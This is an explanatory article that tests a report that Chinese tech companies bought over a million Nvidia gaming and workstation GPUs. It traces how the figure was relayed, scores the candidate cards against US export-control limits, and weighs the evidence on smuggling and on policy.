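# The report that Chinese AI companies bought one million Nvidia GPUs in a single year

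## What was reported and what is needed to judge it

Tom's Hardware reported on 13 October 2026, in *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, that Chinese technology companies had bought more than one million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to make up for a shortage of computing power for AI. The article relayed a Financial Times story that cites industry insiders. Most AI developers use chips from Nvidia, an American company, and since 2022 the US government has limited which chips it may sell to China. The cards in the report belong to product lines that Nvidia designs for desktop computers, and Tom's Hardware described them as complying with the US rules.

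### Chips, cards and accelerators

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Games use it to repeat the same simple arithmetic for every point on the screen. Most of an AI model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which also takes many parallel calculations, so a chip made for games can also run a chatbot. A card is a circuit board that holds one GPU and its memory and slots into a computer. Nvidia's gaming and workstation GPUs normally reach buyers on cards, so a million of these GPUs means a million cards. Some GPUs are later moved to other boards. AI Business, citing an earlier Financial Times report, described gaming chips in China that had been removed from their original boards and mounted on new ones for use in makeshift clusters.

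An AI accelerator is any chip that data centers use to train or run AI models, whether or not it is a GPU. The term describes how a chip is used, while "gaming" and "workstation" describe product lines, so a workstation card that runs a chatbot in a server is being used as an accelerator. Market researchers may not count it as one, which greatly affects any comparison of the million cards with market-share figures.

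Nvidia sells its gaming cards under the GeForce RTX name. Its workstation cards carry the RTX PRO name and go to professionals, traditionally for rendering, simulation and 3D modelling, according to a Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026). Cards from the two lines can share a chip. The gaming flagship, the RTX 5090, and the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia put on its website in September 2026, both use a chip called GB202 with 21,760 computing cores. They differ in memory. The gaming card has 32 gigabytes (GB) and the workstation card 84 GB, though the workstation card reads its memory more slowly, at 1,398 GB a second against about 1,792. (The RTX PRO 5500 serves here only as an illustration. Deliveries in bulk had not begun when the million-card story came out.)

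A card's memory limits which AI models it can hold. A model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. At one byte each, 70 billion parameters fill 70 GB. A model of that size fits on one 84 GB card, with 14 GB left for working data, but it needs at least three 32 GB cards, which have to pass results to one another. Speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. A chip running a simple model like this has to read every parameter to produce each small piece of text. At 1,398 GB a second, it can read 70 GB about 20 times a second, so a single user would get at most about 20 pieces of text a second, however fast the chip can calculate.

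Nvidia's data-center chips, such as the H200 and the newer B300, are designed with these limits in mind. Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second, about 3.4 times that of the RTX PRO 5500. Data-center chips also have fast direct links to one another, so thousands can work on one task. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) likewise describes workstation chips as meant for powerful professional computers and the most advanced AI processors as meant for large clusters. AI Business said clusters of gaming chips might not work well, partly because the connections between the chips have limited speed. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, compared the practice to making art with a kitchen knife, "doable, but the effect is suboptimal".

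The label "workstation card" is a poor guide to where a card ends up. The RTX PRO 5500 draws up to 600 watts and comes in a design for server racks, with air or liquid cooling. 字母榜 concludes from this that its only real destination is a company's machine room.

### Training and inference

Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. In pre-training, which is part of training, the model learns from a very large body of data. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) explains in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* that this stage takes more computing power than any other in a model's development. Many chips work together to pre-train a large model and have to exchange results at every step, so slow links leave them idle. Inference is easier to divide up, because a company can put a copy of the model on each card or small group of cards and send each question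 to whichever copy is free.

For this reason most commentators assume that Chinese companies want desktop cards for inference, which is a sensible default, but the evidence no longer supports treating it as a rule. In early December 2026, Liu reported in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had recently found they could train models on these chips by connecting large numbers of them. 정 adds that the tests concerned the pre-training of small models, and that linking many cards raises power consumption and running costs.

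### What Nvidia may sell to China

The US Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips through licences. Sellers can export chips below certain performance limits to China without a licence, and these chips are called "export-compliant". Sellers have to apply for a licence to export chips above the limits, and the department can refuse, approve with conditions, or judge applications case by case.

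The department first set such limits in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's best data-center chips of the time, the A100 and H100. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the test, and the licence requirement then covered those two chips and the RTX 4090, the strongest gaming card at the time. Chips bought as "gaming" cards are therefore not automatically legal to export.

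In response to the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed the H20, a data-center GPU, specifically for sale in China, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. The H20 was slower than the H100, but it was the most powerful AI processor that Nvidia could legally sell in China until April 2025, when the company disclosed that it now needed approval to export this chip too, according to Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. Nikkei Asia found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had aimed to acquire one million H20 chips before the curbs arrived. That figure differs from the million reported in October 2026 because it covered data-center chips and was a target, which the companies may not have reached.

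In July 2025 Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant H20 licences after all. By 2026 attention had moved to the stronger H200. Reuters reported that, as of October 2026, the United States was reviewing H200 exports case by case and attaching conditions to the licences, while the B300 remained off limits to Chinese buyers. Chinese companies could still rent advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, but the Commerce Department restricted this on 16 November 2026. According to 정, exporters now need a licence to ship AI chips to overseas data centers that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. That rule came five weeks after the million-card story, so it cannot explain the purchases reported there, though it may well have affected later demand.

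Chinese buyers need permission from both the American and Chinese governments. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) notes that Beijing requires Chinese companies to get approval before importing even Nvidia chips that comply with American export rules. Beijing has also intervened against particular products. In September 2025, for example, the internet regulator told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

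### The buyers, their Chinese suppliers and IDC

China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the buyers of workstation cards. ByteDance owns TikTok and sells computing power through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. Alibaba is an e-commerce group, and Tencent is a social media and video gaming company that runs the chatbot Yuanbao.

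These companies may sell chips to one another. Chen cites a report in Caijing, a Chinese business outlet, that Tencent and Alibaba bought GPUs from ByteDance's stockpile in early 2025. Tencent reportedly bought mainly H20s. ByteDance called the report untrue. If such sales happen, adding up each company's purchases will count some chips twice.

Five Chinese suppliers come up repeatedly in the coverage. Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, is the largest of them in AI accelerators. Alibaba is a customer of Nvidia and also competes with it through T-Head, its chip design unit. Kunlunxin belongs to Baidu, the search engine company. Cambricon designs AI chips, and Hygon makes both AI accelerators and general-purpose server processors.

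IDC is an American market research firm that estimates how many AI accelerators each supplier ships. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's latest estimate that Nvidia had 34% of China's data-center market in the first half of 2026. This is a share of the number of chips, regardless of how powerful or expensive each one is. IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

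### The questions to ask

A careful reader can take the number apart in this order.

1. Where does the figure come from, and what period does it cover? Tom's Hardware put "in a single year" in its headline, but its opening sentence has "more than 1 million" and no dates. Other outlets that repeat the Financial Times story do not add a second source. It is also easy to pick up the wrong million. Besides the H20 target of 2025, China Money Network mentions about one million chips made abroad that count towards China's domestic supply.

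2. Which cards can the figure include, and did US rules allow Nvidia to sell them to China? "Gaming and workstation" spans products that differ several times over in memory and computing power, and the strongest of them may need a licence.

3. Why did companies with very large budgets buy desktop cards for AI? A shortage of better chips is the obvious explanation. Price, software and the rules of two governments could each have played a part.

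4. How much computing power do a million cards add? A count gives a modest card the same weight as a flagship, so the cards have to be converted into a common measure before anyone can compare them with H200s or with Huawei's chips.

5. How can Chinese companies have bought so many Nvidia cards while Nvidia's market share fell? The answer depends on what IDC counts as an AI accelerator, and also on dates, because IDC's estimate covers six months and the headline claims a year.

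6. How do the purchases compare with the later orders for the RTX PRO 5500? An order is a request for cards, a purchase is a completed sale, and a delivery is cards received. Reuters reported Chinese orders for more than six million of these cards, and one of its sources said that Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Anyone who sets a number of orders beside a number of purchases can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

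7. How much of the claim can a reader accept as it stands, and what further evidence would settle the rest?

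## Tracing the figure to its source

Most readers got the one-million figure third-hand. Unnamed insiders gave it to the Financial Times, and Stephen Warwick then repeated it in an article for Tom's Hardware. At each step, a writer could have rounded the number, shortened a description or added a date. The Financial Times requires a subscription, so many people who repeat the figure have probably seen only Warwick's wording or something derived from it.

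### The headline and the opening paragraph

The headline of the Tom's Hardware article and the paragraph that opens it differ on five points.

| Point | Headline | Opening paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "1 million" | "more than 1 million" |
| Buyers | "Chinese AI companies" | "Chinese tech companies" |
| Products | "Nvidia GPUs" | "gaming and workstation GPUs" |
| Period | "in a single year" | none given |
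| Legal status | "export control-compliant" | none given |

Where the headline and the paragraph conflict, the paragraph is safer to rely on, because headlines have to be short and editors often write them. The headline's omission of "gaming and workstation" is the most misleading of the five, since someone who reads only the headline will picture a million data-center chips.

"More than 1 million" is a minimum. The true number could be 1.05 million or 1.4 million, whereas "about one million" would also have allowed 950,000. It makes sense to use one million in calculations, and the result is a lower bound if the insiders are right.

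"Tech companies" describes Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent better than "AI companies", which suggests firms whose main business is developing models, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. China Money Network names the three large groups as the companies acquiring Nvidia's workstation chips, and links DeepSeek and Zhipu with data centers full of Huawei chips. "Tech companies" also covers server makers and firms that rent out computing power, which matters for double counting.

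The period is harder to settle. In Warwick's text the words "this year" belong to another fact, the doubling of China's own AI chip output. Someone who ran the two facts together would get "in a single year", though the phrase may equally come straight from the Financial Times. There are three possible readings:

- The companies bought the cards between January and September 2026. That makes about 111,000 cards a month.
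- They bought them within some period of twelve months, or about 83,000 a month.
- The million is a running total with no fixed start. If it began in the autumn of 2024, for example, the rate was about 42,000 a month.

It is reasonable to assume by default that the figure covers twelve months, because that is the only period anyone has published. A common mistake is to assume it covers nine months and scale it up to a full year, which gives 1.33 million, a number nobody reported.

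China Money Network explains that Chinese firms turned to gaming and workstation chips because US controls prevent Nvidia from selling them its advanced AI processors. That motive could lead a company to buy legal cards, smuggled cards or both. The two models that China Money Network names, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000, are workstation cards. 字母榜 cites media reports that some vendors modify RTX 5090s, which are gaming cards, or build custom servers around them, to supply computing power for AI. Gaming cards can need a licence, as the RTX 4090 does, so "compliant" may not fit every card in the million. The headline also describes the chips as flooding the market, but 字母榜 describes a shortage in which some traders are hoarding cards and holding out for higher prices.

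### How relays change a story

Suspicion of a few words in a headline may seem excessive. Other coverage of Chinese chip purchases shows how easily relays go wrong.

The China Money Network text summarises an article from Moneycontrol, an Indian news site. It covers much of the same ground as Warwick's article and came out on the same day, so both probably go back to the Financial Times, though the summary names no source. It doesn't mention the one million figure. It puts Chinese demand for AI chips at more than five million, with a forecast of more than ten million "in 2023", three years before the article appeared. The original presumably had a later year. The spending figures also conflict, because the three big companies' capital spending could reach about $104 billion "this year", yet their spending on computing power alone might reach $193 billion in 2026.

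A second case comes from the market-share story of the same day. 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, wrote that IDC had not said whether Nvidia's share included its most advanced chips, the B200 and B300. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a post on an investors' website that draws on the same Reuters story, states that the data exclude those chips. AdValorem cites IDC for this and may have had better information, but more likely the uncertainty was lost as the story was retold. The headline also refers to one quarter, although the data cover half a year.

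Later reports can also turn a target into an order, or treat ordered chips as delivered. In 2025, Nikkei Asia reported one million H20s as a target. Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20* says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered a million. It then treats the chips as part of a national stockpile, while conceding that it is unclear whether Nvidia filled all the orders. Warwick uses "bought" for the gaming and workstation cards, and any conclusion drawn from the figure depends on the Financial Times having meant completed purchases.

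### What insiders can and cannot establish

In the first sentence, Warwick credits the number only to the Financial Times. In the second, insiders "claim" that the buying spree shows how much China still relies on American hardware. The natural reading is that the insiders supplied both the number and the interpretation, but the reporters may have worked out the total from other material and asked insiders what it meant. A total worked out that way could be more or less reliable than an insider's guess.

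Even if insiders supplied the figure, each of them normally sees only one part of the trade. A distributor knows how many cards passed through its own warehouse, a purchasing manager at a cloud company knows what that company bought, and an engineer at a server maker knows how many cards went into its machines. To get a national total, somebody has to add the parts together or scale one part up. Without a published method, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened or repeat the calculation.

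Adding the parts together can count the same card several times. Suppose a distributor imports 300,000 cards and sells them to a server maker, which builds them into servers for a cloud company. All three firms can truthfully report buying 300,000 cards, but adding their reports gives 900,000, three times the real number. Counting at only one level, such as cards that reached their final user, avoids this problem, though resale between final users, like the H20 sales that ByteDance denied, would still inflate the count. The count could also be too low, because small buyers and smuggled cards may go unnoticed.

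Another weakness is that the figure has no breakdown by model. Even if the total is exactly one million, the GPUs could be mostly modest gaming cards or mostly top workstation cards.

The sources may also have an interest in how large the number is. A trader with a warehouse full of cards gains when buyers believe that the tech giants are buying up the supply. The sums are considerable, since 字母榜 reported in October that the RTX 5090 was selling for more than 50,000 yuan, roughly $7,000. Employees of a large buyer have reason to give a low number or none, because their imports need Beijing's approval. Nvidia has reasons to favor either a high or a low number. 凤凰网 noted that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly complained that US restrictions force the company to hand Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. A million cards would support the argument that Chinese companies still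 want American chips, but it would also draw the attention of officials in Washington to a product line they could restrict next. These interests don't make the figure false, but "industry insiders" could describe any of these people, so a reader doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down.

Whether the insiders know the figure independently matters more than how many of them there are, because three people who heard it from the same distributor count as one source.

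A comment from Nvidia would help more than another insider, since the company knows how many cards it ships to its partners, though not necessarily where they all end up. The opening paragraph in Tom's Hardware has no comment from Nvidia or any buyer. Nvidia had not replied to a request for comment on the IDC story when 凤凰网 published its version. A lack of comment is weak evidence, though, because companies often decline to discuss sales in a market this sensitive.

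### Testing the figure against budgets and better-sourced counts

Despite these weaknesses, the estimate could still be roughly right, and comparing the cost of the cards with the companies' budgets shows whether it is possible. At 50,000 yuan each, a million cards would cost 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. At $11,400 each, the list price of the RTX PRO 5500, they would cost $11.4 billion. (That card was not among the purchases and is used here only as a high price.) China Money Network puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in 2026 at around $104 billion, if their plans hold. The cards would take up 7% to 11% of that, which is affordable. This is a weak test, because three million cards at the lower price would cost $21 billion, about a fifth of the budget, and would also be affordable. The budget makes only much larger numbers, such as ten or twenty million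 cards, implausible.

A Financial Times story about purchases in 2024 had much fuller sourcing. It used estimates from Omdia, a research firm, and TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips than anybody* relayed the details. Omdia counted only Nvidia's Hopper data-center chips for that calendar year and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. These were still outsiders' estimates, but because each buyer had its own number, rather than being part of a single total for "Chinese tech companies", anyone could compare Microsoft's number with its spending, and Microsoft could dispute it.

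Stock-exchange filings are even better sources. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) describes one from 13 October, the day of the million-card story. Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards. The filing gives the buyer, the model and the quantity, and a listed company risks action by its regulator if it files something false. It would take fifty purchases of that size to reach a million. But the filing records an agreement, not a delivery, and Tansun warned that shortages or foreign technology rules could delay the cards or reduce their number.

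The million-card estimate is well below both standards. It is decent evidence that Chinese companies bought very large numbers of these cards, probably at least hundreds of thousands, but poor evidence for any exact total. A fair citation would be "Chinese tech companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards, according to industry insiders cited by the Financial Times." This leaves out "in a single year" and "export-compliant", which are safe to add only if they appear in the Financial Times article itself. Anyone with a subscription can also check there whether the verb is "bought" or "ordered", whether the insiders gave the number, how many insiders there were, and what part of the industry they work in.

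### Other figures close to one million

On the same day, 13 October, news outlets reported a nearly identical IDC figure for a different category of chip. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives it as 1.016 million "alternative accelerators", meaning AI accelerators that are not GPUs. This figure does not confirm the Financial Times story, although "more than one million chips" could describe both. Chinese manufacturers dominate the category, according to Radar Digital, and their chips compete with Nvidia's. The IDC count also covers only six months, and it tracks what suppliers shipped rather than what insiders believe customers bought.

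The same IDC report contains a second figure that could be misread as a million Nvidia GPUs. AdValorem gives the number of GPU accelerators shipped in China in those six months as 991,000, but that total covers every supplier. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators of all kinds in the period, so at least 313,000 of the GPUs came from other companies.

The table lists these alongside two other figures of one million that turn up in searches on the subject. Only the first row counts gaming and workstation cards as such.

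| Figure | What it counts | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that Chinese tech companies bought | "A single year", in the headline only | Industry insiders, through the Financial Times |
| 1.016 million | AI accelerators in China that are not GPUs, mostly from Chinese makers | January to June 2026 | IDC |
| 991,000 | GPU accelerators in China from all suppliers | January to June 2026 | IDC |
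| 1 million | Nvidia H20 data-center chips that three Chinese companies sought or ordered | Before the US curbs of April 2025 | Unnamed sources, through the press |
| About 1 million | AI chips made abroad that count towards China's domestic supply | 2026, projected | China Money Network, which names no source |

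## Identifying the cards and checking them against US export rules

The published figure has no breakdown by model, so a reader has to infer which cards it could include. It cannot include any card that Nvidia had not delivered by 13 October 2026, when the purchase was reported. The specifications of the remaining cards determine which ones Nvidia may sell to China freely and which need a licence.

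### The candidate cards

Nvidia makes slower versions of its strongest cards for China, usually with a D in the name. The table lists the likely candidates, using the RTX 5080 to represent the weaker gaming cards, which Nvidia sells in China unchanged.

| Card | Launch | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Launch price | Named in coverage of Chinese buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | December 2023 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 12,999 yuan | No |
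| RTX 5080 | January 2025 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | $999 | No |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 | Yes, by 字母榜 |
| RTX 5090D | January 2025 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 16,499 yuan | No |
| RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 16,499 yuan | No |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 2025 | 48 GB | 1,344 GB/s | About $4,500 | Yes, by China Money Network |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2025 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | About $8,500 | No |
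| RTX PRO 6000D | Mid-2025 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | About 50,000 yuan | Yes, by China Money Network |

Only three of these names come from the coverage, and none comes with a quantity. The other five are inferences from dates and specifications.

Tom's Hardware wrote of "gaming and workstation GPUs", so the total should include at least one gaming model. The coverage names only the RTX 5090, which Nvidia cannot freely sell to China. If the gaming cards in the total are legal, the best guess is the RTX 5090D V2, because it is the strongest gaming card in the table that needs no licence. However, a buyer who cared more about price could have chosen a weaker card.

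There is better evidence for the RTX PRO 6000D as a workstation candidate, but it probably doesn't account for most of the million. According to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025), several Chinese companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands, but Beijing then told them to cancel. Nvidia later discontinued the card, and its price in China reportedly doubled, as 권 noted. Demand clearly recovered, but a discontinued card is unlikely to account for several hundred thousand sales.

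Launch prices are a poor guide to what buyers paid. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, or roughly 14,000 yuan, but 字母榜 found it selling in China for more than 50,000 yuan. Dividing a spending total by the launch price therefore overstates the number of cards by a factor of about 3.5.

The table omits the RTX PRO 5500, which dominated the news a week after the million-card story, because no company could have received one by 13 October. Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. The card could be among the million only if the insiders were counting orders, which would contradict the word "bought".

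### How the US rule scores a card

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, lists AI chips in an entry numbered 3A090. It rewrote the entry in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and that version still supplies the basic test. The test starts from a score called Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

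TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes the speed for short numbers. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts.

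A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, whatever its maker designed it for. Chips designed or marketed for data centers also face limits at lower TPPs, depending on their performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry. Some slower or less dense data-center chips fall under a second part, 3A090.b. Cards that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt from the density limits if their TPP is below 4,800.

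To score a card, start with the figure that Nvidia advertises as "AI TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second on AI arithmetic. For the RTX 5090 this is 3,352, measured with 4-bit numbers and with sparsity. Sparsity is a technique in which the chip skips half the numbers in a suitably prepared table because they are zero, and the advertised figure counts the skipped work as if the chip had done it. The export rule doesn't, so the figure has to be halved:

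3,352 ÷ 2 = 1,676

1,676 × 4 = 6,704

The RTX 5090 is therefore about 40% over the limit. For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia advertises 2,375:

2,375 ÷ 2 = 1,187.5

1,187.5 × 4 = 4,750

That is 50 points, or 1%, below the limit. The two cards have the same number of cores, memory and bandwidth because Nvidia restricted only the D version's AI arithmetic. A card's core count is therefore weak evidence of its legal status.

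| Card | Advertised AI TOPS | Bit length | TPP | Below 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | 1,177 | 8 | 4,708 | Yes |
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 4 | 3,602 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 | No |
| RTX 5090D and 5090D V2 | 2,375 | 4 | 4,750 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 2,064 | 4 | 4,128 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | About 4,000 | 4 | About 8,000 | No |

The RTX PRO 6000D is not in this table, but Stan describes it as a card that Nvidia cut down to meet the US rules, which implies a score below 4,800.

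The most common mistake is to forget the halving, which gives the RTX 5090D a score of 9,500 and makes a legal card look illegal. Another is to multiply every advertised figure by 4. The multiplier for the older RTX 4090D is 8, because Nvidia quotes its performance with 8-bit numbers. People who read the regulation can also double the result by accident. Its formula includes a factor of 2 because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one step, but Nvidia's figure already counts them as two.

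### Why the data-center label matters

The GB202 chip in the RTX 5090 family measures about 750 square millimetres. The RTX 5090D's performance density is therefore 4,750 ÷ 750, or 6.3, above the limit of 5.92. Nvidia would need a licence to sell the same product for data centers. A data-center product built on this chip would have to score below 2,400 to avoid both parts of the entry, which is half the limit that applies when the card is called a gaming or workstation product.

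A card's classification depends on how its maker designs and markets it, so putting a gaming card in a server later does not change it. For some notifications, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters for a data sheet or other document showing whether a product is meant for data centers or consumers. Workstation cards are harder to classify because an official could reasonably ask whether the rack version of the RTX PRO 5500, or of any other workstation card in the million, is designed for a data center.

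### The memory limit

A card can pass the TPP test and still need a licence because its memory is too fast. The memory limit doesn't appear in the published entry. The government set it in letters to chip companies in April 2025, when it restricted the H20 and other chips with comparable memory or link speeds. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told its Chinese customers that chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB a second or more would need a licence.

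Nvidia's later products fit a limit of 1,400 GB a second very closely. The RTX 5090D, at 1,792, would exceed it, and in August 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D V2, with the same TPP but a bandwidth of 1,344. The RTX PRO 6000D runs at 1,398. It is based on the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792. Removing an eighth of the memory, along with its connections to the chip, would leave 84 GB and 1,568 GB a second. Nvidia must also have slowed the memory itself to reach 1,398, and it is hard to see why except to stay below 1,400. The RTX PRO 5500 also runs at 1,398, which suggests that the limit still applied in September 2026.

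The original RTX 5090D was therefore probably legal to export for only about three months. Cards that reached China before April 2025 remained legal to resell there, but any later shipment would have needed a licence, which is not apparent from the card's TPP alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026 with the H200 in mind, uses a different memory figure. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The bandwidth figure is not a new export limit. It helps determine which chips qualify for more lenient licence review. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but the bureau no longer presumes that it will refuse.

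The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are well within those figures, so Nvidia could in principle apply to sell them, but the conditions would make large sales difficult. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers, so Nvidia would have to sell at least 600,000 RTX 5090s in the United States to ship 300,000 to China under licence. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples from each shipment. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, but most gaming cards come from factories in Asia. The coverage of the reported one million GPUs doesn't mention any such licences.

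Gaming cards above the TPP limit have one other legal route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, last updated in November 2024, contains an exception for products that are not designed or marketed for data centers. An exporter notifies the bureau in advance, and the bureau can object. Each notification can name only one end user, and distributors may not take part, so the exception suits a sale to one known company much better than ordinary retail. The summary "may not be sold to China without a licence" is fair for the RTX 5090 but omits this exception.

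The rule on overseas data centers came too late to change the result of checking the million GPUs against US export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November 2026.

### What "compliant" can mean

People usually call a card compliant when its specifications are below the limits, but whether a particular sale was legal also depends on the buyer and the use. Zhipu, for example, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so a supplier needs a licence to sell it even an American card below those limits.

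The regulations also restrict exports for supercomputers in China, defined partly as machines that perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within a limited space. An RTX 5090D performs about 105 trillion, so roughly 1,900 of them in one large room would reach that level. A seller who knew of such a plan might need a licence even though each card passes the TPP test.

A Chinese company still needs a licence to buy restricted cards through a foreign subsidiary. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the requirement applies to companies with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips are going. If a Chinese company's Singapore office bought an RTX 5090 without a licence, the purchase would break the export rules, but a count of purchases by Chinese companies might well include it.

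### Evidence that restricted cards reach China

The headline calls the million GPUs "export control-compliant," which would be wrong for any restricted cards among them. There is good evidence that restricted Nvidia products reach China, but much less evidence about how many of them are gaming or workstation cards.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, provides the most concrete figures. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The 56 chips averaged about $30,000 each, which suggests they were data-center products. Even if spent entirely on RTX 5090s at $7,000 each, the $13.4 million would have bought only about 1,900 cards, or 0.2% of a million.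 C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips explicitly named in public documents.

A Financial Times investigation suggests a much larger trade. It estimated that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips into China in three months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. At $7,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 140,000 RTX 5090s, a noticeable part of the million. But the investigation concentrated on the B200, a data-center chip, so gaming cards were probably a small share of the total. Nvidia replied that building data centers with smuggled products makes little technical or financial sense, because it provides no support for them. That is a reasonable point about racks of B200s, but it applies less to gaming cards, which people commonly run without Nvidia's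 help.

The RTX 5090 price that 字母榜 quoted is more direct evidence about gaming cards, because a card with a market price in yuan is presumably on sale in China, though some sellers may use "5090" loosely for the D versions. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware outlet, also found people in China buying, selling and repairing banned Nvidia GPUs. It observed that inside China this is an ordinary market. American law restricts the export, but Chinese buyers may see nothing unusual about the card. An insider counting purchases in China would have no particular reason to separate restricted cards from permitted ones.

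Trade in the most advanced products continued into autumn 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for B300 racks had reached $2.8 million. This price suggests that smuggled supply falls far short of demand, but it isn't evidence about desktop cards.

This evidence makes it likely that the million includes some restricted cards, perhaps tens of thousands, though nobody has published a count. Most of the total is probably compliant, because Nvidia could deliver permitted cards in bulk through its ordinary distributors. The mix of restricted and permitted cards doesn't affect the total number and has only a modest effect on the combined computing power. If 200,000 of the million were RTX 5090s and the rest were RTX 5090D V2s, the combined TPP would be about 8% higher than if all of them were V2s.

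The legal status matters much more for conclusions about policy. If the million sales were legal, the rules as written let through a great deal of computing power, and reducing it would require new limits. If a large part of the million was smuggled, the government could reduce the flow by enforcing existing limits. People who cite the figure as proof that China evades export controls are assuming smuggling, but the headline they rely on describes legal sales.

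### Where the limit should lie

Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs for the situation, according to the headline of Stan's article. The limit's age supports that argument. Officials set the limit at a TPP of 4,800 in October 2022, just below the 4,992 of the A100, a data-center chip from 2020. By 2025 the RTX 5090, a gaming card with a list price of $1,999, exceeded the limit by 40%. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese data-center chip, has a TPP of around 12,000 by outside estimates, nearly twice that of the RTX 5090. Nvidia can fairly ask what the United States gains by withholding the weaker card from China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the curbs mainly hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

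Supporters of the controls can reply that a fixed limit is meant to become stricter over time. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies several years behind, the limit should not rise whenever Nvidia releases a better product. They can also argue that how many chips Huawei can make matters more than how good its best one is. According to the Financial Times story, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, China had doubled its production of AI chips in 2026 and still could not meet demand from its biggest technology companies.

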